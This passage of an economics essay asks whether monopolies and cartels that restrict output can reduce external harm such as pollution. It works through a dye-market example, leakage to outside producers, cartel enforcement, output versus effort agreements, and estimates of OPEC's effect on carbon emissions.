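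Courts can make polluters compensate the outsiders they harm. Oates and Portney (2001), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy*, note that liability can control pollution efficiently if going to court is cheap and the link between cause and effect is clear. A laundry next to a brickworks could probably prove its case, but thousands of people who each breathe slightly dirtier air from many chimneys would find it much harder.

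A single firm also has a reason to limit the harm that competing firms would do to one another. Suppose $12 of the $30 of damage from a barrel falls on other dye works, which must filter the river water before using it. Each of many small works would ignore this cost to the others. An owner of all the works would count it, and would cut the damage by $4 a barrel at a cost of 80 cents. She would still ignore the $18 that falls on everyone else.

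Charles Goetz and Buchanan studied harm of this kind within an industry. As Hay and McGowan restate their argument, a tax on output alone would not make a competitive industry efficient, because the firms would still produce in the wrong way as well as in the wrong amount. According to *Pecuniary and Technological Externality, Factor Rents, and Social Costs* (1969), the best structure for harm within an industry depends on the kind of effect and on whether the firms use inputs in the same proportions, so a single owner is not always best.

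### Monopoly and quality

Even where customers care about safety, a monopolist may supply the wrong amount of it. Suppose that the owner of the dye works could make every barrel safer to handle for $9. The buyer who values this most would pay $20 extra, and the others would pay progressively less, down to $4 for the fortieth. Together the 40 buyers value the change at $480, which is more than the $360 it would cost. But she can raise her price by only $4 without losing the fortieth buyer, so she would earn $5 less on every barrel. Selling fewer barrels at a higher price would not make up for this, so she leaves the dye as it is.

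Spence identified this problem in his 1975 paper *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*. A monopolist who sets one price and one quality attends to the buyers who are close to leaving, because they determine what price she can charge. The price doesn't reveal how much her other customers value quality, so a regulator who wants to correct her choice has to find out the average value across all buyers, which is difficult. *Quality and Imperfect Competition* explains that a distortion arises whenever the buyers close to leaving value quality differently from the rest, and that quality can end up too low or too high. If the buyers close to leaving cared most about safety, she would supply more of it than buyers as a group would choose to pay for.

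Competing dye works could sell a plain dye at $20 and a safer one at $29, and let each buyer choose. A monopolist can also offer a range, but she has a reason to make the cheaper dye worse, because if it is too good, buyers who would have paid for the expensive one will take it instead. Mussa and Rosen found in *Monopoly and Product Quality* that a monopolist almost always sells a given customer lower quality than the customer would get under competition.

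*Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television* (Crawford and Shum, 2007) applied that model to American cable companies. It estimated that quality fell short of what it should have been by at least 11 to 45 per cent of the quality offered. Companies under local regulatory oversight charged more but provided better service and more quality per dollar.

In *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, a later study of the same industry, Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019) found that between 1997 and 2006, quality was 23 to 55 per cent higher than was best for society, and prices 33 to 74 per cent higher. They attribute this to competition from satellite television at the expensive end of the market. They calculate that without this competition the cable companies would have degraded quality, as the older theory predicts. But customers would have preferred smaller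 and cheaper packages to the ones it led to, so competition does not reliably produce the right quality either.

All of this concerns quality that buyers value, so it gives no reason to expect that a monopolist who improves her product will also protect people who never use it.

### The cost of winning and defending a monopoly

The owner's profit is a full gain to society only if she spends nothing to get and keep her monopoly. At damage of $30 a barrel, the monopoly is worth $1,600 to her, and rivals want it. If she and her rivals together spend more than $400, a quarter of that profit, on lobbyists, lawsuits or idle plant built to deter newcomers, the monopoly is no longer better for society than competition.

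They could easily spend more. In a common model of such contests, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals for a $1,600 prize would each spend $400, and their combined $800 would cut the monopoly's contribution to welfare from $1,200 to $400, half of what competition provides. With five rivals, total spending would reach $1,280, and society would be better off without any dye.

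Some of this money may buy something useful. In a passage Rasmusen quotes, Klein and Leffler argued that firms which cannot compete on price will compete away their profits by spending on firm-specific assets. A well-equipped shop or a trusted brand may have some value to customers. And if the government auctions the right to be the only seller, the winning bid goes to the public and isn't wasted.

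Direct regulation attracts lobbying too. Oates and Portney describe a 1975 argument by Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that firms will prefer quotas to taxes if the quotas keep new competitors out. In the dye market, a tax of $30 and a free quota of 50 barrels lead to the same output and the same price of $50, but the government collects $1,500 under the tax and the works earn no profit, while under the quota the works keep the $1,500. A government that sets out to regulate pollution can therefore end up creating a cartel. Rules that are stricter for new plants than for old ones can also protect existing firms.

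### Harm that moves to other markets

Buyers who give up dye may switch to something else that does damage. When each barrel of dye does $30 of external harm, replacing competition with monopoly cuts sales by 40 barrels and raises total welfare by $400. That gain disappears if each lost barrel leads to $10 of external harm elsewhere, as it would if buyers replaced a third of the lost barrels with the same amount of an equally harmful pigment.

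The workers and materials that the dye industry no longer uses move to other industries. Making 40 fewer barrels frees $800 worth of them. If those industries do 50 cents of uncompensated damage for every dollar of these inputs, that alone would cancel the $400. Hammer would have courts leave effects in distant markets to Congress. That may be a sensible division of work, but the effects still count toward the total.

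A corrective tax on dye alone has the same weakness because it also reduces dye sales, though by 25 barrels rather than 40 when treatment is available. The government can instead charge everyone who discharges the same waste, including the pigment makers, whereas monopolies arise where entry is difficult, which may not be where the damage occurs.

Some of the displacement is out of paid work. Higher prices reduce what a wage will buy, so people may work less. The loss is greater because taxes on wages already discourage work. Fullerton and Metcalf modelled this for a monopolist whose product pollutes. Restricting pollution reduces the firm's profits, which makes its owners poorer and leads them to work more. It also raises prices, which leads people to work less. With plausible figures, they found that the second effect was larger, so monopoly reduced the benefit of environmental policy.

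Who receives the extra money then affects efficiency as well as fairness. In their model with competing firms, a government avoids the loss in the labour market if it collects all the money from scarce pollution permits and uses it to cut taxes on wages. If it gives firms the permits for free, prices rise and there is no revenue to cut taxes with. To show how serious this can be, they cite a 1996 calculation by Bovenberg and Goulder, in which the best carbon tax may be zero or even negative if carbon emissions do only $25 of damage a ton and wage taxes stay as they are. A monopolist's price rise resembles the free permits because buyers pay more and the owner keeps the money.

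### When taxes and rules are unavailable

The case for tolerating market power as a second best must assume that governments will not, or cannot, act on the harm directly. If the town can charge the dye works for their damage, it has little reason to accept the monopolist's 40 dirty barrels.

Doubts about government intervention are older than Pigou's tax. Medema notes that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick saw external harm as common but hesitated to recommend state action because they feared it might do more harm than good. The economist George Stigler went further in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit.

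Oates and Portney think Stigler's theory fits environmental policy poorly. Pollution rules usually arise because people object to the damage, and often impose heavy costs on the polluting industries. The studies they survey find that interest groups influence these rules, but that the benefits and costs to society often affect government decisions too. On that evidence, the degree of political failure varies from one harm to another.

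The American programme for sulphur dioxide was a compromise that worked politically. The Clean Air Act of 1990 limited emissions from power plants and let the companies trade permits. Congress gave the permits away on the basis of past emissions, which, according to Fullerton and Metcalf, helped win enough support to start the programme. Rasmusen reports that national sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 23 million tons in 1990 to 11 million in 2008 and 3 million in 2017. Other rules and changes in fuel contributed to that fall, so it does not measure the effect of trading alone, but it does show that large reductions are possible without relying on monopoly.

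Other harms are harder to regulate. Damage may cross borders, appear decades later or be impossible to trace to its source. Even for ordinary air pollution, the same charge everywhere would be crude. Rasmusen cites estimates that a ton of fine particles does about $250 of damage in rural Klamath, Oregon, and nearly $42,000 in Hudson, New Jersey. A monopoly restricts output without anyone making such estimates, but without them nobody can tell whether the restriction is too small or too large.

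Market power can also help to block better remedies. The monopolist's profit is $1,600 if she pays nothing for the damage and $756 if she pays in full, so she would gain by spending up to $844 in every period to stop the charge from becoming law. Owners of competing works might resist the charge too, especially those who would have to close, but once the industry had adjusted, the survivors would earn an ordinary return with or without it. Competing owners would also have to persuade one another to share the cost of a campaign, which the monopolist could fund alone.

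## What changes when the restriction comes from a cartel

A single owner of all the dye works can decide alone how much dye to sell. A cartel needs separate firms to agree, and it seldom includes every producer. Some firms refuse to join, some operate under another government, and new ones may open once the price rises. Economists call the producers outside a cartel the competitive fringe, or outsiders. In an agreement to slow down AI, the outsiders would be the developers that had not signed. The share of a cartel's cut in output that outsiders replace is called leakage.

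### Outsiders replace part of the cut

Suppose a cartel withdraws C barrels of dye from the market. The price then rises until buyers want no more than the barrels still on sale. For each dollar on the price, buyers give up D barrels and outsiders make S more. A rise of x dollars therefore closes the gap when Dx + Sx equals C, which makes x equal to C/(D + S). Buyers end up with Dx fewer barrels, so

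Net reduction = C × D/(D + S)

Outsiders replace the rest of the cut, a share of S/(D + S), which is called leakage. If S is three times D, leakage is three-quarters. In the dye market, D is one barrel per dollar. If S is three barrels per dollar, a cut of 40 barrels raises the price by $10, so buyers take 10 fewer barrels and outsiders make 30 more.

D and S are measured in barrels, so leakage depends on the outsiders' market share as well as how readily they expand. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in price reduces purchases by half a per cent and leads outsiders to make 2 per cent more. Leakage is 29 per cent if outsiders supply a tenth of the market and 67 per cent if they supply half. Leakage can also be low in the first year, when outsiders are already working at full capacity, and rise later as they build new works. But buyers also adjust over time, and the net reduction can grow if they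 find substitutes for dye.

If every barrel is equally harmful, harm falls in proportion to the net reduction in output. But outsiders' barrels may do more harm than members'. When the cartel cuts C barrels, outsiders add S/(D + S) times C barrels, so total harm rises if an outsider's barrel does more than 1 + D/S times as much harm as a member's. If S is three times D, an outsider's barrel would have to be more than a third more harmful. For example, if each member's barrel does $30 of damage, the cut of 40 barrels prevents $1,200 of damage, but the 30 barrels that outsiders add cause the same amount if each does $40 of damage.

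Pollution rules can also cause leakage. *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017) describes an agreement among Dutch energy companies to close five coal plants, about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The Dutch competition authority objected that other polluters would acquire the plants' carbon allowances under the European trading system and emit more. As long as the total number of allowances stays the same, closing plants this way mostly moves carbon emissions elsewhere, whatever D and S are.

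### Production moves to costlier firms

Outsiders usually have higher costs than the members whose sales they replace, or they would have been selling more already. Suppose members can make any amount of dye at $20 a barrel. Outsiders make none at that price, but they make three more barrels for each dollar the price rises above $20. The members make the most profit, $400, by selling 40 barrels at $30 each. Outsiders sell another 30 at that price, so the total is 70. The monopolist also sold 40 barrels, but at $60 each, and nobody else sold any.

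Those 30 barrels cost $25 each on average, but members could have produced them for $20, so $150 is wasted. *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017) calls this misallocation, meaning that high-cost producers make more of a given total output and low-cost producers make less. It estimates that market power caused over $100 billion of this waste in the oil market between 1970 and 2014.

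If each barrel does $30 of damage, total welfare is $800 under competition, $900 under the cartel and $1,200 under the monopoly. The cartel figure would be $1,050 if members made all 70 barrels themselves. Like the monopoly, the cartel beats competition once damage exceeds $20 a barrel, but its advantage over competition is only a quarter of the monopoly's at any given level of damage.

That comparison soon reverses if producers outside the cartel are dirtier. Once each of their barrels does more than about $33 of damage, the cartel is worse than competition. Total damage is still lower than under competition, but by too little to offset buyers' losses and the extra cost of production.

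Oil that is more expensive to produce tends to be dirtier. Asker and colleagues (2024) illustrate how this matters for a cartel with six oil fields, numbered from the cheapest to the most expensive. A cartel owns the first three. Under competition, fields 1 to 4 run at full capacity and field 5 nearly does. The cartel shuts field 3 and runs field 2 only in part, which raises the price enough to bring field 6 into use. The world burns less oil, but more of it comes from fields where extraction takes more energy, and often from heavier crude that takes more energy to refine. They estimate that for OPEC, the fall in volume matters far more than the dirtier mix.

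A cartel can also misallocate production among its members. Of the two dye works from earlier, one makes a barrel for $20 and the other for $40. The cartel would profit most by closing the $40 works and paying its owner to keep it closed. If the owners cannot pay each other, perhaps because payments would expose a secret agreement, they have to divide up the sales. With quotas of 30 barrels for the cheaper works and 10 for the other, both owners earn more than under Cournot competition, but the 40 barrels cost $200 more to make than if the cheaper works made them all.

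### Why members cheat

Suppose two dye works with equal costs agree to share the monopolist's output. Each sells 20 barrels at $60 and makes a profit of $800. If one keeps its promise, the other does best by selling 30. The price then falls to $50, and the firm that cheats makes $900 while the other makes $600. If both abandon the agreement and compete as Cournot firms, each makes $711. Both would cheat if the market opened only once.

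Firms that meet year after year can punish cheating. Suppose each works keeps to its 20 barrels as long as the other does, and competes for ever after if the other cheats. Economists call this a trigger strategy. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit next year, which is lower if owners are impatient or expect the market to disappear. Keeping the agreement is worth 800/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 900 now and 711 in every later year, or 900 + 711δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if

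δ ≥ (profit from cheating − profit in the cartel) / (profit from cheating − profit under competition)

An owner will keep the agreement if a dollar next year is worth at least 100/189 of a dollar today to the owner, or about 53 cents. With ten works, the threshold rises to 75 cents, because each owner has a smaller share of the cartel's profit to lose and more to gain by expanding.

Members who are too impatient to keep to the full restriction may still keep to a milder one. If each of the two works agrees to sell 25 barrels, keeping the agreement requires a δ of only 0.14. When damage is $30 a barrel, the resulting total of 50 barrels is the best output for society, so a cartel that can sustain only the milder restriction can be better for society than one that sustains the full restriction.

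All of this assumes that members discover cheating within a year. If it takes four years, the cheat collects $900 four times before the punishment starts, and δ has to be at least 0.85. False alarms weaken an agreement too. If each year brings a one-in-four chance of a false alarm that sets off permanent competition, the two works need a δ of 0.71, because each has less future cooperation to lose by cheating. Better monitoring helps by catching cheats sooner and clearing firms that have kept their word. Hashimzade, Hatsor and Jelnov (2024), in *Green antitrust conundrum*, name papers by George Stigler (1964) and by Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) as the starting points for the study of collusion, much of which concerns when such agreements enforce themselves.

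A legal agreement can use auditors and contracts, which are mostly unavailable to a secret one. Van Moer's *Horizontal agreements about the use of a natural resource* (2024) quotes 2023 European Union guidelines under which an agreement on a sustainability standard is more likely to achieve its aim if it includes a system for monitoring compliance. But illegal cartels can also last. According to Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025), the European Commission found that carmakers ran a cartel from May 2002 to September 2017 over the recycling of scrapped cars, and that their trade association organised the meetings and contacts.

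Monitoring doesn't help with firms that never join. Suppose three equal dye works earn $400 each as Cournot competitors and would earn $533 each in a cartel of all three. If one stays out while the other two act as a single seller, the outsider earns $711 and the two members earn only $356 each. Each works would therefore like the other two to restrict output without it, but those two would earn more with no agreement.

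### Agreeing on output or on effort

Firms can also agree on how they make a product instead of how much they sell. Schinkel and Spiegel found in a model that this is usually not the better way to reduce a product's harm, even though an agreement to produce more cleanly or safely targets the harm directly.

Their model has two firms with similar but not identical products. Each firm first chooses its effort v, which stands for things like cleaner energy, better conditions for farm animals or fair wages. Effort adds v dollars to what buyers will pay for each unit, and costs the firm rv²/2. After seeing each other's effort, the firms choose how much to sell. The first firm's price is

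p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is higher the more alike the products are. The firms care about effort only because buyers will pay for it.

Schinkel and Spiegel compared four arrangements between firms. They found that effort is highest when firms agree on output only, second highest when they make no agreement, third when they agree on both output and effort, and lowest when they agree on effort only.

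The table shows the results for a market in which a exceeds unit cost by $80, γ is one half and r is 2. The model leaves out harm to people who don't buy the product, so the table adds an assumed external harm of $60 per unit, less $1 for every dollar of v.

| What the firms agree on | Effort (v) | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profit | External harm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
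| Output only | $26.67 | 71.1 | $1,896 | $2,370 | $2,370 | $1,896 |
| Nothing | $21.69 | 81.4 | $2,482 | $2,368 | $3,116 | $1,734 |
| Output and effort | $16.00 | 64.0 | $1,536 | $2,560 | $2,816 | $1,280 |
| Effort only | $15.24 | 76.2 | $2,177 | $2,438 | $3,410 | $1,205 |

Part of what a firm gains from extra effort is business taken from its rival. When the two firms choose effort together, they count that gain against the rival's loss, so they agree to spend less on effort. In the table, external harm rises by 9 per cent even though they sell fewer units. An agreement on output has the opposite effect because it raises the profit on each sale. Each firm then has more reason to win customers, and since it can no longer do so by cutting its price, it competes through effort.

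This ranking is surprising because competition authorities have tended to take the opposite view. They treat agreements on output or price as the most serious offence and have been more open to agreements on effort. In the Netherlands, North Sea shrimp fishermen argued that limiting their catch would promote fishing methods that damage the seabed less. A court was willing to consider coordination on such methods but ruled out any restriction of output. If Schinkel and Spiegel are right, this policy permits agreements on effort, which reduce it, and forbids the agreements on output that would increase it.

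The case for output agreements depends on how much harm each unit does and whether buyers will pay for effort. If each unit in the table did $40 of harm before any effort instead of $60, an output agreement would still reduce harm by about a third, but total welfare would be slightly lower than with no agreement. If buyers would pay nothing for effort, firms would make no effort under any of the four arrangements, and an output agreement would reduce harm only by reducing sales, as a monopoly does.

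Firms may not want the output agreement either. In the table it raises their joint profit by only $2, because they spend most of the gain competing through effort. *Production agreements, sustainability investments, and consumer welfare* (Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, 2022) extends the model to effort that also changes the cost of each unit, and finds the same ranking of output agreements, no agreement and effort agreements. It also finds that whenever an output agreement benefits buyers, it lowers the firms' profits, so firms would not form one voluntarily. For products as alike as those in the table, buyers gain only if r is below about 0.87, and firms gain only if it is above about 1.98.

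European law exempts an agreement only if buyers get a fair share of its benefits. Schinkel and Spiegel examined a rule that an agreement must leave buyers no worse off. In the table's market, this rule would require firms in an output agreement to sell as much as they would without one, and effort would fall to $20.34, below its level with no agreement. A firm normally gains from effort partly because its rival responds by selling less. The rule fixes both firms' sales, so that part of the gain disappears.

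Effort agreements work better when one firm's effort also helps its rival. For example, buyers may hear that some chicken farms have improved without knowing which, so every farm's reputation benefits. Oxera's *When to give the green light to green agreements* (2021) argues that such spillovers can make cooperation on effort good for both firms and society. Schinkel and Spiegel's model gives the same result if the spillovers are large enough. At the table's value of γ, an effort agreement produces more effort than no agreement if a firm's effort benefits its rival's product more than a quarter as much as its own. It produces more effort than an output agreement if that share exceeds about 37 per cent.

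Agreements on output and agreements on effort also differ in how easily firms can enforce them. Schinkel and Spiegel considered firms whose effort is built into their plants, so they can change it only occasionally. The longer effort stays fixed, the easier it is to enforce an agreement on output, because a firm that cheats faces a longer period of competition before the firms can renegotiate. An agreement on effort becomes harder to enforce, because a firm that breaks it keeps its advantage until its rival can rebuild. If effort can never change, the threat of later punishment is useless, and the firms need a contract to enforce an agreement on effort.

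Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Leonard Treuren later tested the result in a more general model, which they summarise in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement* (2021). Effort agreements still reduced effort when firms cared about doing good for its own sake, competed on price, or kept some competition under the agreement. The published version, *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* (2024), concludes that external harm might justify an agreement on output but not one on effort, and that a legal minimum standard always does better for buyers and sellers together.

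### Evidence from cartels and the laboratory

European regulators have caught firms doing roughly what the model predicts. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million after finding that five carmakers had the technology to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement and had colluded to limit its use. Truck manufacturers likewise agreed to delay cleaner engines. These cases show that agreements on effort can turn out badly, but not how often they do, because regulators look specifically for harmful agreements.

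Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2025), in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, ran a laboratory test. Two participants played firms. Each chose whether to sell a "fair" or an "unfair" good to a third participant, then set a price. Every sale of the unfair good cost a fourth participant money. In some sessions, the firms could first negotiate over which goods to sell. The theory predicted that negotiation would help the fourth participant only when neither firm cared much about that person. Those firms would agree to sell different goods, which would weaken price competition and bring the fair good onto the market at a higher price.

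Selfish pairs sold more of the fair good when they could negotiate. Across all pairs, though, negotiation had no significant effect on the share of fair goods sold, on prices, or on the gains of buyers and sellers. How much the participants cared about the victim mattered more. Two further experiments gave broadly similar results. In one, the harm was a carbon emission, and in the other, the firms could agree only that both would sell the fair good. These results support the pessimistic view less than the theory alone would suggest, since coordination did not reduce fair trade overall. But the firms chose between two goods, so the experiments leave out the gradual cuts in effort on which Schinkel and Spiegel's result depends.

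Field studies of competition and responsible conduct have also produced conflicting results. Gomez Martinez and colleagues cite one that found lower toxic emissions at plants that faced more competition, and another that found Chinese firms' environmental performance worsened when competition increased.

### Agreeing to use less of a harmful input

Firms can also agree to limit an input. Suppose each dye works uses river water and can replace some of it with recycled water at greater expense. Van Moer asks which input limits firms would accept if they cared only about profit and had to set prices separately. This depends on how the limit affects the cost of an extra unit. If each works may take only a fixed amount of river water, every extra barrel of dye needs more recycled water and costs more to make. Every works then charges more, and their joint profit rises. If the rule instead fixes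 the ratio of river water to recycled water, a works can expand by using more of both, so the firms gain nothing by agreeing to it.

Of the permitted limits, firms prefer the fixed total, because it raises prices by a given amount while saving the least of the resource. They would rather fix prices directly if the law allowed it. For people downstream, the limit on water is better than price fixing, since it saves more water for the same harm to buyers. But the firms choose how strict to make the limit based on their profits, as a monopolist does with her output.

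Somebody outside the cartel therefore has to check what its members are doing. Hashimzade and colleagues model firms that ask permission to collude, claiming that clean technology is too expensive to adopt otherwise. Only the firms know its true cost. If the authorities are confident that the cost is high, they don't check because it doesn't seem worth the expense, and the firms charge the high price even when the technology is cheap. Committing to investigate every high price would stop this, but the authorities would have to pay to investigate honest firms too. When the authorities are fairly sure of the cost either way, the commitment is worth making only if investigations are cheap. When they are unsure, it is worth making only if investigations are expensive, because without the commitment they would then investigate too rarely to deter anyone.

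## Measured cases: oil, tobacco, cement and energy prices

Whether market power has offset external harm in an industry depends on how much the industry would have sold under competition. Nobody can observe that amount, so economists estimate it from costs and demand. They have done this in most detail for oil, because cost records cover almost every oil field in the world and carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever people burn the fuel.

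Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, and other producers joined later. The members supplied about half the world's oil in the 1970s and have supplied about 40 per cent since the mid-1990s. They own much of the oil that is cheapest to produce. *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2019) puts the average cost of a barrel from Ghawar in Saudi Arabia, the world's largest field, at about $3, compared with $12 for offshore oil in Norway and $24 for shale oil in North Dakota. Competing owners would use the cheap oil first, but expensive fields have run for decades while much of the cheap oil stayed in the ground.

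### A simulated competitive market

Asker and colleagues (2024) compare world oil output from 1970 to 2021 with a simulation of what competing owners would have pumped. The data come from Rystad Energy, a Norwegian consultancy, and cover 41,008 fields, of which 15,017 had produced oil. For each producing field, Asker and colleagues calculated the cost per barrel by dividing the year's spending by the year's output. For the others, they used Rystad's estimate of the field's break-even oil price.

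They also had to estimate how buyers would respond to cheaper oil. When the world economy booms, prices and sales rise together, which can make it look as if buyers don't mind paying more, so they used only the price changes that went with changes in production costs. They found that a $1 rise in price reduces world consumption by about 70 million barrels a year. De Cannière (2025), in *Pump it?*, calculates that when demand responds this little to price, a 10 per cent price rise cuts sales by only about 1.6 per cent.

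The simulation meets each year's demand from the cheapest fields available. A field can produce oil only after its discovery, and in most cases it can produce no more than a tenth of its reserves in a year. An owner can sell each barrel only once, so she must also choose when to sell it. If she can make a $40 profit on a barrel today and values next year's profit at 5 per cent less than this year's, she will wait only if the barrel will earn her more than about $42 next year. Harold Hotelling worked out this rule for exhaustible resources in 1931. In the simulation, prices adjust until no owner would gain by moving her last barrel to a different year.

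Under competition, the world would have burned more oil in every year except 2016, 2020 and 2021. The price gap was especially large in 1980, when oil cost $94.90 a barrel and the simulated competitive price was $11.10.

Asker and colleagues calculated each barrel's emissions by adding up those from extracting, refining and burning the oil. An average barrel releases 0.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 82 per cent of it from burning. A Saudi barrel also releases about 0.54 tonnes, and a Canadian one about 0.63. Replacing a Saudi barrel with a Canadian one therefore raises emissions by about a sixth, while leaving a barrel in the ground avoids all of its emissions.

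### Fewer barrels and dirtier barrels

Actual oil production released 67.7 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide than competitive production would have, or about four years of current emissions from oil. Asker and colleagues split the difference in two. They first kept each year's output at its actual level but assigned it to the fields that competing owners would have used. Those fields were cleaner, so climate damage fell by $1,512 billion. They then raised output to the competitive level, which added $5,586 billion of damage. On balance, market power prevented $4,073 billion of damage, assuming a tonne of carbon dioxide does $250 of harm.

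| Assumptions | Damage avoided by fewer barrels | Damage added by dirtier barrels | Net damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 a tonne | $5,586 billion | $1,512 billion | $4,073 billion |
| $250 a tonne, refining emissions assigned to the country that refines the oil | $5,213 billion | $923 billion | $4,290 billion |
| $190 a tonne | $4,245 billion | $1,149 billion | $3,095 billion |
| $250 a tonne, every barrel equally dirty | $5,406 billion | none | $5,406 billion |

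(Some rows are a billion out because of rounding.)

Multiplying 67.7 billion tonnes by $250 gives almost $17 trillion, four times the reported total, because the reported total is a present value. The figures fit discounting damage by 5 per cent for each year after 1970, which would count a tonne released in 2020 at about $19. NBER's *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC’s Collusive Behavior* (2025) gives a carbon price of about $60 a tonne for the same study, which is the discounted total divided by the number of tonnes.

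Discounting also magnifies the effect of the dirtier barrels. Allowing fields to differ in carbon content reduces the tonnes saved by only 3 per cent, but their value by 25 per cent. Competing owners would have used the cleaner fields early, when discounting gives each tonne the most weight, and the dirtier ones later.

The estimate for dirtier barrels is rough because the carbon data are national averages for 2015, which miss differences between fields in the same country. Asker and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound. Their March 2025 reissue has the same headline results. They calculate that the restriction made the world about 0.03°C cooler in 2021 than it would otherwise have been.

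*The Impact of OPEC on Climate Change*, by the Washington research group CEPR, also finds that OPEC reduces emissions, using a much simpler calculation. It uses published estimates of how oil supply and demand respond to price, and assumes that other producers' oil causes 20 per cent more emissions per barrel than OPEC's. On most of these estimates, other producers replace 27 to 54 per cent of the oil OPEC withholds, so withholding a barrel prevents 36 to 68 per cent of the emissions it would have caused.

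CEPR's formula probably overstates leakage because it treats outsiders as if they supplied the whole market. If supply and demand respond equally to price, the formula gives leakage of 50 per cent and a carbon saving of 40 per cent. With outsiders supplying 60 per cent of the market, leakage would be about 38 per cent and the saving 55 per cent.

### How much of the effect is due to OPEC

Besides the cartel, the simulation removes wars, taxes, subsidies and governments' preference for domestic oil. The high price of 1980, for instance, followed the Iranian revolution, and Iraq invaded Iran that September. The paper's abstract attributes the whole $4,073 billion to OPEC's market power, but the method can't show that market power accounts for all of it.

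The 2019 study found that producing the world's oil between 1970 and 2014 cost $916 billion more than it would have if the cheapest fields had always been used first. It attributes $148 billion to $233 billion of this, or 16 to 25 per cent, to OPEC's market power. More than half of the extra cost arose within countries that didn't use their own cheapest fields first. Nobody has made a similar division for carbon. OPEC's share may be larger there, since many of the other distortions mainly affect which fields produce oil, while a cartel deliberately reduces total output.

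OPEC's part also depends on which other distortions remain, as the theory of the second best would suggest. Asker and colleagues usually removed the other distortions before measuring it, which gave $105 billion to $163 billion when they counted costs until the fields run dry. They then left the other distortions in place and assumed that, without a cartel, OPEC's fields would face obstacles like those they had inferred for fields elsewhere. OPEC's part was $144 billion when they matched each OPEC field to outside fields with similar costs, and $845 billion when they assigned the obstacles at random.

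The competitive benchmark is hard to imagine. In the 2019 simulation, three fields in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would have supplied over 90 per cent of the world's oil in the 1970s. The two governments would then have had a strong incentive to raise the price, even without OPEC.

Some scholars doubt that OPEC restricts output at all. The political scientist Jeff Colgan argued in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that membership has little or no effect on how much oil a country produces, and that members routinely exceed their quotas. This is good evidence against treating OPEC as a disciplined cartel, but it doesn't rule out restraint by Saudi Arabia and a few neighbours, who could hold back oil without a formal agreement.

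De Cannière modelled the core members' choices from 1990 to 2019 to estimate how far they act together, on a scale from 0, if they take the price as given, to 1, if they restrict output as a single profit-seeking owner would. The simulated prices and quantities came closest to the real ones at 0.17. In the dye market with no outsiders, that would mean selling 68 barrels instead of the monopolist's 40, about as many as six Cournot firms would sell. But because oil buyers cut back so little when the price rises, even a weak restriction can raise the price considerably.

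### Oil that people burn later

Hotelling showed that a monopolist usually extracts a resource more slowly than competing owners would, and Robert Solow remarked in 1974 that this makes the monopolist the conservationist's friend. But oil that OPEC leaves in the ground this year can still be pumped later, so slower extraction does not necessarily reduce the total amount extracted.

Suppose a region holds 80 barrels of oil that cost nothing to pump. In each of two periods, buyers take Q barrels at a price of 100 − Q dollars, and a dollar earned in the second period is worth 80 cents in the first. Competing owners sell 46.7 barrels in the first period at $53.33 and 33.3 in the second at $66.67, so a barrel is worth the same to them in either period after discounting. A monopolist sells 41.1 barrels and then 38.9, which delays the burning of 5.6 barrels but still leads to all 80 being burned.

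Asker and colleagues acknowledge that market power mainly changes when emissions happen. But their total stops in 2021, so emissions postponed beyond that year are counted as if they would never happen.

The value of a delay depends on how the harm from a tonne changes over time. If the harm stays at $250 and the discount rate is 5 per cent, a ten-year delay is worth about $100 a tonne. If the harm rises by 3 per cent a year, as De Cannière assumes when she calculates the best carbon tax, the delay is worth about $49. If it rises at the discount rate, the delay is worth nothing.

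Delaying oil sales can permanently reduce how much oil is burned if people stop wanting oil before its owners have sold it all. High prices may help reduce demand. CEPR points out that the price rises of the 1970s led Americans to import more fuel-efficient cars. But owners who expect demand to fall have a reason to sell sooner. De Cannière simulated carbon taxes that start at $50 a tonne and rise at different rates. For about the first 15 years, the faster-rising taxes led to lower oil prices than a constant tax did, because owners hurried to sell before the tax went up. The cartel also held back less oil.

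Expensive oil can also push people towards dirtier fuels. *The black paradox* models an oil monopolist whose competitors sell coal and renewable energy. By restricting oil output, the monopolist can bring into use coal that would otherwise have stayed in the ground permanently, and raise emissions in the long run. The simulation by Asker and colleagues covers only oil, so counting any coal that people burned instead would lower the $4,073 billion estimate.

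### Whether the world gained

Asker and colleagues conclude that the $4.1 trillion of avoided climate damage far exceeded the $916 billion of extra production costs. Their comparison leaves out the usual objection to monopoly, that some people who would have paid more than the cost of producing a barrel went without. In *The Economic Cost of OPEC's Control of Global Oil*, Asker estimates OPEC's total cost for 1970 to 2014 at $5.7 trillion, which is more than the avoided damage. About 85 per cent of that cost came from these lost trades.

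The two totals are not calculated on the same basis, though. The reduction in oil consumed comes to about 41 billion barrels after discounting. Dividing the $4.8 trillion loss from forgone trades by that number gives about $118 a barrel, more than oil cost even in 1980. A forgone barrel can't have been worth that much, since its would-be buyer refused to pay the going price. The $5.7 trillion is probably undiscounted or based on a different estimate of demand.

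At $250 a tonne, the carbon dioxide from one barrel of oil does about $136 of damage. The missing barrels of 1980 would have been worth between $11.10 and $94.90 each to buyers, or $53 on average if the demand curve is a straight line. So even if those barrels had cost nothing to produce, leaving them unsold was worthwhile as long as a tonne of carbon dioxide did more than about $97 of damage.

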